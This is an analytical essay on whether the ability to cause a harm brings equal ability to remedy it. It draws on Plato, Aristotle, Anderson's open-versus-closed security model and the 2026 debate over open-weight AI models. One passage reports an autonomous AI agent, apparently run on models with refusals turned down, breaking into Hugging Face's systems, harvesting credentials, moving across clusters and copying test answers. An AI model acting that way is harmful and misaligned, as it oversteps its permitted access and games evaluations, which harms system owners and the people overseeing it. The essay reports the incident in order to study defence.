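# Whether the power to cause a harm implies equal power to undo it

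## What it means to undo a harm

Many arguments about dangerous knowledge and tools assume that whoever has the power to cause a harm has equal power to undo it. On this view, a laboratory that understands a virus well enough to spread it also understands it well enough to stop it, and a programmer who can break into a system can also repair it. People who favour releasing powerful AI models to everyone rely on a version of this assumption when they hold that giving everyone a capability helps defenders at least as much as attackers (the defensive symmetry argument).

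Some everyday cases count against the claim, but they settle little while the words "undo" and "equal" are so loosely defined, and defenders of the claim do not have such cases in mind. Anyone can accidentally knock a vase off a shelf in under a second, but putting it together again takes a skilled restorer, many hours and all of the pieces, and the result is still a mended vase. A thrown stone is a stronger counterexample, because the thrower chooses the moment and the direction but, once the stone is released, has no more control than a bystander over where it lands.

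### Four meanings of "undo"

Suppose a factory's waste pipe leaks into a town's wells. Someone who talks of undoing the harm could mean any of the following:

- stopping it, by closing the pipe so that no more poison reaches the water;
- protecting the people it has not yet hit, with filters or bottled water;
- restoring the people it has already hit to the health they had before;
- compensating them, in money or otherwise, for what restoration cannot give back.

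International lawyers draw nearly the same lines. The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, adopted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, set out what a state owes after it breaks an international obligation. In the Centre for International Law's text, the state must stop the act if it is continuing and, where circumstances require, offer guarantees that it won't happen again. It must also make restitution, which means to "re-establish the situation which existed before the wrongful act was committed". Compensation covers any financially assessable damage that restitution does not repair. For any injury that neither can repair, the state must give "satisfaction", which may be a formal apology.

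The Articles on State Responsibility excuse a state from restitution where it is materially impossible, or where the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. The duty to repair a harm falls on the state that caused it, but the ability to repair it may lie with somebody else or with nobody. Under the Articles, a breach by an act that does not continue happens at the moment of the act, even if its effects go on. A state occupying a province can end the breach by leaving, but a state that has sunk a ship has no continuing act to end.

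Protecting people whom the harm has not yet reached has no article of its own. Guarantees of non-repetition come closest, but they concern future acts, not the spread of a past one. When a harm spreads, most of what can usefully be done is protection of this kind. A vaccine protects people who have not caught the disease and, if enough people take it, slows the spread, but it does not bring back the dead. A software patch removes a flaw and so shuts out later intruders, but it does not retrieve files that an earlier one copied. A correction to a false claim warns people who have not yet met it and stops some others from repeating it, but it does not return the votes and money that people gave because they believed it.

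All three are remedies in the ordinary sense, and they mostly stop a harm and protect people from it. So if one person worries about those who will die in the first months of an epidemic, and another answers that scientists can make a vaccine, the second has changed the meaning of "undo".

### Four meanings of "equal power"

"Equal" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the same knowledge is enough both to cause the harm and to undo it, that the same actor can do both, that undoing takes no longer than doing, or that it costs no more. Someone can accept any one of these claims without the others. For example, a burglar and a locksmith may know the same things about a lock, but the locksmith has to visit every house on the street, while the burglar needs only one.

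A very old story contains something close to the claim that the power to cause a harm implies equal power to undo it. Hyginus, in *Fabulae*, a Latin collection of myths, tells how Achilles wounded Telephus, a son of Hercules, with the spear of Chiron. The wound grew more painful each day, and Apollo's oracle told Telephus that only the spear that had made it could heal it. When the Greeks asked Achilles to cure him, Achilles replied that he did not know the art of healing. Ulysses then pointed out that the god had named the spear, not Achilles, so they scraped the spear, and Telephus recovered.

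In the story of Telephus, the spear that wounds him can also heal him, but very little else about the harm and the cure is symmetrical. Achilles, who inflicted the wound, has no idea how to repair it, and Ulysses has to work out what the oracle meant. Although the wound took a single blow, Telephus has to wait for an oracle and a visit to King Agamemnon before he is cured. He also has to snatch the king's infant son and threaten to kill him to get treatment, and afterwards he shows the Greeks the way to Troy in return. The argument that a tool serves attack and defence alike is a claim about the instrument only. It may be true, but it leaves open who can undo the harm, how long that takes and who bears the burden.

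Four meanings of "undo" and four of "equal power" make sixteen possible claims. Few people would defend the claim that victims can be restored as quickly as they can be harmed. The claim that the knowledge needed to harm people also helps to protect others is much more plausible and has a long history.

### Plato and Aristotle

In Plato's *Republic* (333e–334a), Socrates questions Polemarchus, who thinks justice consists in helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates argues that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also the best at guarding against one, that the person who best knows how to guard against disease is also the best at secretly passing it on, and that the man who is good at stealing a march on the enemy is also a good guardian of an army. He concludes that whoever is a skilful guardian of a thing is also a skilful thief of it. Since the just man is good at guarding money,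 he must also be good at stealing it, and Polemarchus has to admit that the argument points that way.

Plato did not expect readers to accept the conclusion. The translator Paul Shorey notes that the fallacy is intentional, and that Aristotle answered it by distinguishing a faculty from a habit. The just man may well have the skill to steal, but being just is a settled disposition, not a skill. This answer avoids the conclusion about justice without disputing the premises about skill.

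Those premises give decent but limited support for sameness of knowledge. Socrates reasons from attack to defence with the boxer and the general, but from defence to attack with disease and money. The symmetry claim needs the move from attack to defence. The opposite move is a reason for worry, since it implies that every expert in protection is a potential expert in harm. The support is also limited because none of his examples goes beyond protection to repair. Being able to slip a punch does not enable a boxer to mend a jaw, and one guards people against disease while they are still well.

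In *Metaphysics* Book Theta, chapter 2, Aristotle separates powers that involve reasoning from powers that do not. A hot thing can only heat, but medicine "can produce both disease and health", because it rests on an account of what health is, and the same account shows, by negation, what the lack of health is. He adds that medicine deals with health by its own nature and with disease only, in a sense, accidentally.

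Disease is defined by way of health, which makes it hard to argue that whoever can cause a disease can also cure it. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, traces this ordering to a difference between the two conditions. Greek doctors took health to be a single thing, a correct balance of the body's elements, and a body can fall short of that balance in innumerable ways. Diseased conditions share only the lack of balance, so a definition of disease has to mention health. A person who understands health therefore understands disease as well, but a person who can cause disease may not understand health. A poisoner needs to know only one way to upset the balance, not what all diseases have in common. Aristotle ends the chapter by remarking that whoever does a thing well must also be able to do it, while someone who merely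 does it need not do it well.

Aristotle contrasts two-way powers, which can produce opposite effects, with the power of a hot thing, which can only heat. A fire or a virus has a power of this simpler sort. If anything has a two-way power here, it is the person who understands the fire or the virus.

Many scholars, among them Charlotte Witt, Stephen Makin and Jonathan Beere, read Aristotle's two-way power as a single capacity to bring about either of two contrary results. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* rejects this. It argues that medicine gives the doctor only knowledge of both health and disease, and that nothing happens to a patient until the doctor also wants one of them and has worked out how to produce it. Aristotle observes in *On the Soul* that people with medical knowledge do not always heal, because something other than knowledge controls whether they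 act. I don't think either reading supports the strong version of the symmetry claim.

 Both give the doctor knowledge of the two conditions, and neither makes curing as quick or as cheap as poisoning.

Baker (2020), in *Aristotle on the Nature and Politics of Medicine*, uses the same chapter to argue that a politician who followed Aristotle would see the need for something like the Hippocratic Oath. Baker reasons that a doctor who uses medicine to make someone ill acts contrary to the nature of the art, but that people who want to use it for ends other than health can distort it.

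Aristotle's example of the thrown stone comes from a different argument, about blame. In Book III, chapter 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that people are responsible for their vices, even though an unjust man cannot become just merely by wishing it. He compares the unjust man to someone who has fallen ill through loose living and ignoring his doctors, and who could have avoided the illness at first but now cannot wish it away. "When you have thrown a stone, you cannot afterwards bring it back again", Aristotle writes, but the thrower is still responsible because the act began in him.

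Aristotle says that where we have the power to do something, we also have the power not to do it. With a thrown stone, that power lasts only until the stone leaves the hand. He adds that we control single acts from beginning to end but control only the beginnings of habits, because habits grow by steps too small to notice, "like the growth of disease". An epidemic or a rumour is closer to a habit, because somebody may control how it starts but nobody controls how it grows.

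Another person might still catch a stone in flight, and the sick man might recover under treatment. Aristotle denies only that causing a thing gives a person continuing control over it. The passages are therefore broadly consistent. Plato's examples and the chapter on medicine support two-way knowledge, while the stone example is evidence against two-way control. A doctor can know how to cause an illness and how to cure it, yet be unable to take back a dose the patient has swallowed.

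### Terms for comparing a harm with its remedy

Time-to-harm is the time from when a harm becomes possible, or begins, to when serious damage is done. Time-to-remedy runs from the same starting point to when a working remedy has reached the people or systems at risk. If the remedy takes longer, the difference is the remedy lag.

Suppose the leak in the town's pipe starts on day 0, people fall seriously ill on day 3, and clean water reaches every household on day 10. Time-to-harm is three days, time-to-remedy is ten, and the remedy lag is seven. Both times need to be counted from the start of the leak. If the town counted its response from the day a doctor first noticed something wrong, the delay would look shorter, but just as many people would be ill.

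The remedy chain is the series of steps involved in remedying a harm: noticing the harm, making a remedy, testing it, producing it in large numbers, distributing it and getting people to use it. A water filter that works on a laboratory bench has reached the second step. Knowing how a poison acts may make it much faster to develop a filter, but may not help with delivering filters or getting households to use them.

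A harm is irreversible if no later action can restore the earlier state, however much is spent. Death is an obvious example, and so is the loss of information when no trace survives from which to rebuild the record. Of the law's two excuses from restitution, only material impossibility matches this definition. A harm that somebody could reverse at an absurd price therefore counts as reversible here, though for the victims it may be no different from an irreversible one.

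Remedy lag and irreversibility vary independently. A power cut can take a month to fix and leave little lasting damage, while a fast remedy can still arrive after a few deaths. Regulators have begun to treat the two separately. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports in *EU's general purpose AI code* that developers listing possible systemic risks under the European Union's code must consider, among other factors, whether a risk could materialise faster than it could be mitigated and whether the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

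An AI model's weights are the numerical parameters that "define a model's behaviour" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model can be used only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes positions in between, where a developer may publish the code that runs a model but withhold the weights, or share the weights under a restrictive licence.

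The distinction matters for who can still stop a harm after a model is released. A closed model's developer can cut off a user, but users of an open-weight model can remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. The IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

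## The argument that open AI helps defenders as much as attackers

Supporters of open-weight models mostly grant that criminals can strip out the guardrails, and answer that hospitals, banks and security teams can download the same weights. In its strongest form the defensive symmetry argument runs:

1. Attackers will get hold of capable AI whatever any one developer decides. They can steal it, trick a closed model into helping, or use a model that somebody else has published.
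2. The skill that lets a model find and abuse a weakness is largely the skill that lets it find and remove one.
3. Defenders outnumber attackers and have more money and computing power, so a tool that everybody can use gets more use in defence.
4. The more people can inspect a system, the sooner somebody finds its flaws.
5. Limits on access bind the people who obey them, and attackers don't.
6. So publishing a capable model helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers.

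The conclusion doesn't depend on all of these premises. If attackers will have equally good AI anyway, publishing a model helps them little, even if the model is better at attack than at defence. Someone who doubts that attackers will have such AI has to rely on the claims that attack and defence use the same skills and that defenders outnumber attackers.

### Who makes the argument

The most prominent statement of the claim that both sides need the same tools came on 24 July 2026, in an open letter from Nvidia and 24 other signatories. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that once attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats. The letter came out of an industry push to keep Washington from restricting open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight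 AI ban* (2026) reported that the push began in response to the Chinese company Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories' sentence is about what defenders need in cybersecurity. A developer could meet that need by giving vetted defenders access to a closed model, so the case for open weights also requires an argument about who would get vetted and how fast.

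In a 2024 letter defending open models, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that wide deployment is better because "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". The Columbia Journalism Review quoted the line alongside the fears of critics such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Meta could afford the policy because its business does not rely on selling access to AI models, as Zuckerberg said in remarks that Fortune (2025) recalled. His argument covers only smaller bad actors, and a hostile government is larger than most of its targets.

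The many-eyes version of the argument comes from open-source software and Eric Raymond's slogan that many eyes make all bugs shallow. The letter's signatories apply it to the models themselves, which a broad community could examine and make safer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, applies it in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) to the ordinary software that models help to repair. It divides the work into detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and spreading the patch. A community can share all four tasks in an open project, while only the vendor can see and fix closed code. Hugging Face adds that secrecy protects closed code less than it used to, because AI increasingly helps outsiders work out what a finished program does.

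The slogan is more promising for programs than for published models. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can distribute a patch, whereas fixing a flaw in a published model improves only the next version. The old copies stay in circulation, and the signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

The remaining version of the argument is that restricting AI disarms only people who follow the rules. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reports the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that attackers are already using AI agents and "obviously don't respect any guardrails". He says defenders need the same capabilities, and that open source is the fastest way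 to get them to everyone, not only the biggest companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the worries about cyberattacks credible but agrees that restricting access will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. The argument does not cover unsophisticated actors, who may be the ones a release helps most.

### Anderson's equivalence result

In May 2002 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson put the argument in mathematical form. The debate then was about source code, the human-readable text of a program. Open-source programmers said that publishing it helped users find and fix flaws, while commercial vendors said that it helped attackers. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson argued that under reasonable assumptions both were right and the two effects cancelled out.

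He borrowed a model that engineers use to predict how a program's reliability grows with testing. Testers throw random inputs at the program and fix each bug as soon as it shows itself. Let pᵢ be the chance that a single test sets off bug i. After t tests, the chance that nobody has yet found that bug is e^(−pᵢt), and the chance that the next test sets it off is pᵢ times that. Summing over all the bugs gives the failure rate:

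F(t) = Σ pᵢ e^(−pᵢt) ≈ K/t

After t hours of testing, a program fails about K/t times per hour, where K is a constant that depends on how good the code was at the start. By then testing has removed the easy bugs, and the very rare ones hardly ever cause a failure, so most failures come from bugs that turn up about once in t hours. If K is 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours fails about once in 10,000 hours, which matches what engineers of safety-critical systems had long observed.

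Now hide the source code, so that every bug becomes λ times harder to set off. Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems. Three cases follow from the formula:

- Defenders tested with the source and attackers work without it. Attackers run into the remaining bugs λ times more slowly, and the failure rate falls to K/(λt).
- Both sides work without the source. The defenders' t hours were worth only t/λ hours, so more bugs remain, but the attackers are slower by the same factor. The failure rate is (1/λ) × K/(t/λ), which is K/t again.
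- Attackers have the source, perhaps by theft, and defenders do not. The failure rate rises to λK/t.

If having the source makes testing five times as fast (λ = 5) and defenders have tested for 10,000 hours, attackers need about 10,000 hours to find a way in when both sides have the source or neither does. They need about 50,000 hours if only the defenders have it, and about 2,000 if only the attackers do.

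Anderson works through the case in which defenders had the source during testing and the case in which nobody did. The case in which only attackers have it is a direct extension. The main text of *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, his later and fuller account, prints the sum without the weights pᵢ, and K/(λt) does not follow from that version. It does follow from the weighted sum in his appendix.

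The theorem supports the claim that openness helps defenders as much as attackers, but it can't show that openness is safer. In Anderson's ideal world, it makes no difference in the long run whether a system is open or closed. The theorem does support the fear that restrictions would disarm only those who obey them, since the worst case by far is the one in which only attackers have the advantage. It also supports giving defenders access first, because it is better for defenders alone to have the source than for both sides or neither to have it.

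The result needs one adjustment for AI, because a published model speeds up the search for flaws in everybody else's programs, whereas published source code speeds it up in only one. The cancelling works the same way, but Anderson stresses that K/t holds only at equilibrium, and a sudden release upsets the equilibrium. Suppose a new model makes everyone ten times faster at finding flaws in a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing. The remaining bugs are the ones that slow testing missed, so attackers run into them ten times as often on the first day. By the formula, the failure rate returns to its old level only after another 9,000 hours of testing at the new speed. Defenders who put in a hundred times as many hours each day get there a hundred times sooner, so the claim that they outnumber attackers matters here.

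Equality also requires that there be many bugs, that they be independent, and that testers find them at random and fix them at once. Anderson gives examples of each condition failing. One study found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Many customers rationally delay installing updates because an update can break a critical system. Anderson's team gave one vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Bugs are also not always independent. The processors that protect cash-machine PINs were obscure for about twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

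The argument from numbers is weaker when a system has many rare bugs. Suppose it has a million, each of which shows up about once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one and will find it in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about a thousand bugs, and so has roughly a 0.1% chance of having removed the one the attacker finds. Anderson compares the problem to the Wild West, where bandits can gather against any one bank while the sheriff's men have to guard them all. He also gives the reply that a large community may contain volunteers for even the dullest guard duty.

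Some departures from the ideal favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully when strangers will read their code, users of open products may report faults more usefully, and vendors often don't fix flaws until somebody threatens to publish them. Anderson did not claim to know which effects were largest. "I have not proved that open and closed systems are always equivalent", he wrote, and he called for data.

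### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Supporters of open models got their best-known evidence in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems through the pipeline that processes uploaded datasets. Over a weekend, the agent collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters of machines. Hugging Face detected the break-in with the help of AI that sorts security alerts, then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to establish what the agent had done.

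Hugging Face's staff first sent the logs to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. The team used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, and Hugging Face says such work would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the logs did not have to leave Hugging Face's machines. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the agent had run on OpenAI models, which the company was testing with their refusals turned down.

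The episode is good evidence that people responding to an attack need immediate access to a model that will look at attack material. The time saved is the company's own estimate, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but nobody has disputed that the filters blocked the work. The episode is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. GLM-5.2 sped up one part of the remedy chain, finding out what had happened. Hugging Face still had to close the flaw, rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials, and no analysis could take back the test answers that the agent had copied out. The attack also came from closed models, one of them unreleased and more capable than anything OpenAI was selling, so it is not evidence of how much open weights help attackers. Defenders also seem to have managed without "comparable capabilities", at least for reading logs.

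David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, drew a bolder lesson. Forlini quotes him saying that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face was more careful and wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

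Another remedy for the lockout is to approve defenders in advance. OpenAI has a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models' hacking abilities, and it admitted Hugging Face after the break-in. A company approved beforehand might never have had its requests blocked. ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that the systems best able to defend are either unreleased or open only to organisations with advance approval, and concludes that open models should be the foundation of cyber defence. The disagreement is over whether a developer can vet enough defenders before they need help. A small hospital is unlikely to be among the first approved, but it is also unlikely to have the machines and staff to run a large open model during an attack.

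### When knowing the attack does not supply the defence

All of this evidence comes from software, where whoever understands a flaw can usually fix it. The main objection to the symmetry argument is that software is unusual in this respect. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) raised this objection in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay had borrowed their arguments from computer security. For instance, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month.

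Shevlane and Dafoe ask what decides whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. Their factors come down to these questions:

- Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by working it out or from one another? Would defenders?
- Can each side understand the knowledge and put it to use?
- How many more people will work on a defence once they know of the danger?
- Does an effective defence exist at all?
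- What does it cost to get that defence to everyone who needs it?

Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. Even if a well-funded intelligence agency would get the technology regardless, as some argue, a release also reaches a much larger group who could never have built it. Published code helps the less skilled in particular, and published weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

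For software, the answers to nearly every question favour defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, since flaws are in constant supply and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore accept that publishing software flaws often favours defence, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

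Publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders less in some other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. He saw no simple and complete countermeasure except giving up master keys, and someone would have had to replace the locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. In biology, scientists who learn how to make a dangerous virus cannot always protect people from it, and there is still no vaccine against HIV. Shevlane and Dafoe allow that the prospect of an effective treatment in reasonable time could weigh in favour of publishing, but they object to assuming that scientists will be able to develop one.

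Shevlane and Dafoe placed AI closer to the cases where defence is hard, because so much of its misuse works on people. In one fraud, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud relied on people recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch like a software flaw. Automatic detection is of limited help, since attackers can train their systems to evade the detector, and checking every call would mean surveillance and false alarms. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science.

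The conclusion needs adjusting because AI has changed since 2020. Models now find and repair flaws in software, and the lessons from software apply fairly directly to that use. But a general model that can patch a web server may also help with fraud or biology. Publishing its weights releases all of those abilities together, even though the balance can favour defenders in one use and attackers in another.

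### Amodei's position and the replies

In a post on 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with the letter's signatories about competition and customer control, but did not accept that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely". His example came from biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for developing and distributing Covid-19 vaccines. He denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American firms from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people to fear are unlikely to be legitimate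 American businesses. Instead, he proposed mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

This claim is about remedy lag and would hold even if attackers and defenders had identical models. Amodei raised it as a worry and said that testing should settle it. He also mentioned research on modular training methods that might make open models safer. If a developer could leave the dangerous abilities out of a release, it would no longer have to choose between publishing the whole model and publishing nothing.

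Mike Masnick (2026), the editor of Techdirt, replied that people have made the same complaint about open source for decades. He wrote that programmers have in practice patched flaws faster in open code, while flaws in secret code can go unfixed for much longer. He thought Amodei had offered little evidence that AI was different, and noted that Anthropic, which publishes no open-weight models, stands to gain from rules that burden cheaper rivals. The point about motive is fair, but it also applies to supporters of open models such as Nvidia, which sells the chips on which people run them, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. The history of open source is evidence about software, whereas Amodei's example was a virus, and nobody can protect a whole population from a virus overnight.

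Scott Alexander's argument on Astral Codex Ten does not depend on symmetry. He is neutral about open weights and expects them to prove unsustainable, but he would wait for a first disaster before restricting them. He argues that hacking would do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would then act, long before the internet collapsed. Biological terrorism frightens him more, but he takes comfort because the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed nobody, and because AI should make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. A small attack would then serve as a warning. He concedes that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two stages.

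## The arithmetic of a race between harm and remedy

A natural reply to Amodei's worry about slow remedies is that AI will also help defenders, and so will speed up remedies as much as attacks. Simple arithmetic shows when that reply is good enough.

### Harm that doubles

Suppose a harm starts in one place and doubles every d days, and on day T a remedy reaches everybody at risk and stops any further growth. By then the harm has doubled T/d times, so it has grown by a factor of

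2^(T/d)

If a harm doubles every 10 days and its remedy arrives after 60, the harm doubles six times and grows to 64 times its original size. These round numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular disease or program.

If AI makes both sides four times as fast, the harm doubles every 2.5 days and the remedy arrives on day 15. The harm still doubles six times and grows 64-fold, but in 15 days instead of 60. On these assumptions the defensive symmetry argument is right, for much the same reason that the advantages to Anderson's two sides cancelled out when both had the source code.

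The result changes if nobody can speed up part of the remedy chain. Side effects take time to appear in trial volunteers, for instance, and a hospital may be able to restart its machines only once a month. If such steps take 20 of the 60 days and AI shrinks the other 40 to 10, the remedy arrives on day 30 instead of day 60. But the harm now doubles twelve times in those 30 days, growing by a factor of 4,096.

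| | Doubling time (days) | Remedy arrives (day) | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 60 | 6 | 64 |
| Everything four times as fast | 2.5 | 15 | 6 | 64 |
| Same, but 20 remedy days are fixed | 2.5 | 30 | 12 | 4,096 |
| Same, and the other remedy steps take no time | 2.5 | 20 | 8 | 256 |

In the last row, AI does all the remaining defensive work instantly, and the harm is still four times its level before AI.

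More generally, if F days of the remedy are fixed and everything else on both sides speeds up s times, the harm doubles an extra (s − 1)F/d times before the remedy arrives. In the example, a fourfold speed-up adds six doublings and a tenfold speed-up adds eighteen, although the remedy arrives earlier each time. The number of doublings stays the same only if F is zero, meaning that every step of the remedy speeds up equally, including delivery and take-up.

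Measuring the remedy lag in days can hide how much the harm grows before the remedy arrives. If serious damage means 16 times the original harm, then without AI the harm reaches that size on day 40 and the remedy comes on day 60. With AI, and with some remedy steps still taking a fixed time, the harm reaches that size on day 10 and the remedy comes on day 30. The lag is 20 days in both cases, but the harm doubles twice during it without AI and eight times with AI.

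No harm doubles forever, because it runs out of targets. If one of 1,000 computers is infected at the start, the infection slows as fewer clean machines remain. The usual formula for growth towards a ceiling of N targets is N/(1 + (N − 1) × 2^(−T/d)). It gives about 60 infected machines in the original case and about 800 in the case with fixed steps. The second figure is well below 4,096 only because most of the machines are already infected, which leaves the remedy few to protect.

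Some harms accumulate at a steady rate instead of compounding, such as poison leaking from a pipe or a thief copying files over a connection of limited speed. If such a harm does one unit of damage a day and the remedy arrives on day 60, the total is 60 units. If both the harm and the remedy become four times faster, the total is still 60, because the harm does four units a day for 15 days. If 20 of the original 60 days can't be shortened, the remedy arrives on day 30 and the damage doubles to 120 units, whereas the compounding harm became 64 times worse. Even if the defenders could speed up nothing, a steady harm would be only four times worse.

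### Steps that attackers cannot hurry

Attackers have fixed steps too. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that a break-in usually goes through stages that depend on one another, so one slow stage keeps the whole campaign slow.

Suppose both sides learn of a weakness on day 0, and the attackers need 20 days of preparation that AI can't shorten. Without AI, the harm doubles every 10 days from day 20 to day 60, for a total of four doublings. With AI, it doubles every 2.5 days from day 20 to day 30, which is also four doublings. The total is the same because the defenders also have 20 days of work that AI can't shorten. If AI cuts the attackers' preparation to 5 days but leaves the defenders' fixed steps alone, the harm doubles ten times and reaches 1,024 times its starting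 size.

AI may also fail to speed up the spread itself. Better computers don't make a virus that is already circulating pass between people any faster. If the doubling time stays at 10 days while the remedy arrives on day 30, the harm grows 8 times instead of 64, and defenders are clearly better off even with the fixed steps in the remedy. Equal acceleration is most dangerous when software carries out the harm from start to finish and the remedy depends on people, factories and waiting.

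Defenders can also slow the harm. Lohn's examples include locking an account after too many wrong passwords and holding large file transfers until a person approves them, though these measures are somewhat inconvenient. In the example that ended in 4,096, lengthening the doubling time from 2.5 days to 5 would bring the growth back to 64 without changing the remedy.

If defenders work on the remedy instead, they gain most by shortening its slowest step. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled the race between patches and exploits with separate delays for writing a patch and installing it. They assumed that most patches exist by the time a flaw becomes public and that installation is much slower. In their model, software that writes exploits helps attackers more than software that writes patches helps defenders, but faster installation could matter more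 than either.

### When defenders can finish the job

In the doubling model, extra effort only changes the speed of the race. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, however, defenders might find them all, and then a faster attacker gains nothing.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens as both sides invest more. One of their cases is the zero-day, a flaw that the makers and users of a program don't know about. They suppose that a program has N flaws and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If attackers spend A and defenders spend D, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know is

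S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attackers find, and the rest is the chance that the defenders have missed any one of them. For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

| Effort by each side | Flaws only the attackers know |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so almost every flaw the attackers find is useful to them. Doubling both efforts from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the number of useful flaws the attackers find. Once the defenders have found half of the flaws, further effort on both sides helps the defenders, because they already know more and more of the flaws that the attackers find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It also holds for unequal budgets, though an attacker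 with a larger budget does better throughout.

The same pattern appears in a model of a land invasion. A small army can't cover a long border, so an attacker who chooses where to strike can break through at a thinly defended spot. If both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough troops everywhere, because an attacker can use only so many soldiers in one place.

Four conditions together are enough to produce the pattern. First, a fully defended point is safe. Second, defenders can cover every point fully if they invest enough. Third, at some lower level of investment, attackers can exploit gaps. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but does real damage if it succeeds at any point. Missile defence probably violates the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way long before there are enough of them to cover every point. If each interceptor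 has a fixed chance of missing, then with ten times as many missiles and ten times as many interceptors, ten times as many missiles get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe listed attacks with pathogens among the cases they left for later work.

The calculation for software also makes three simplifying assumptions:

- the flaws that one side finds tell you nothing about which flaws the other side finds;
- nobody adds new flaws during the contest;
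- each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until there are none left.

Relaxing the first assumption can help defenders. If both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, attackers find fewer that defenders have missed. Wide access to the same AI model might have this effect, which would support the symmetry argument, though its supporters seldom mention it. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the basic mechanism still holds when effort has diminishing returns.

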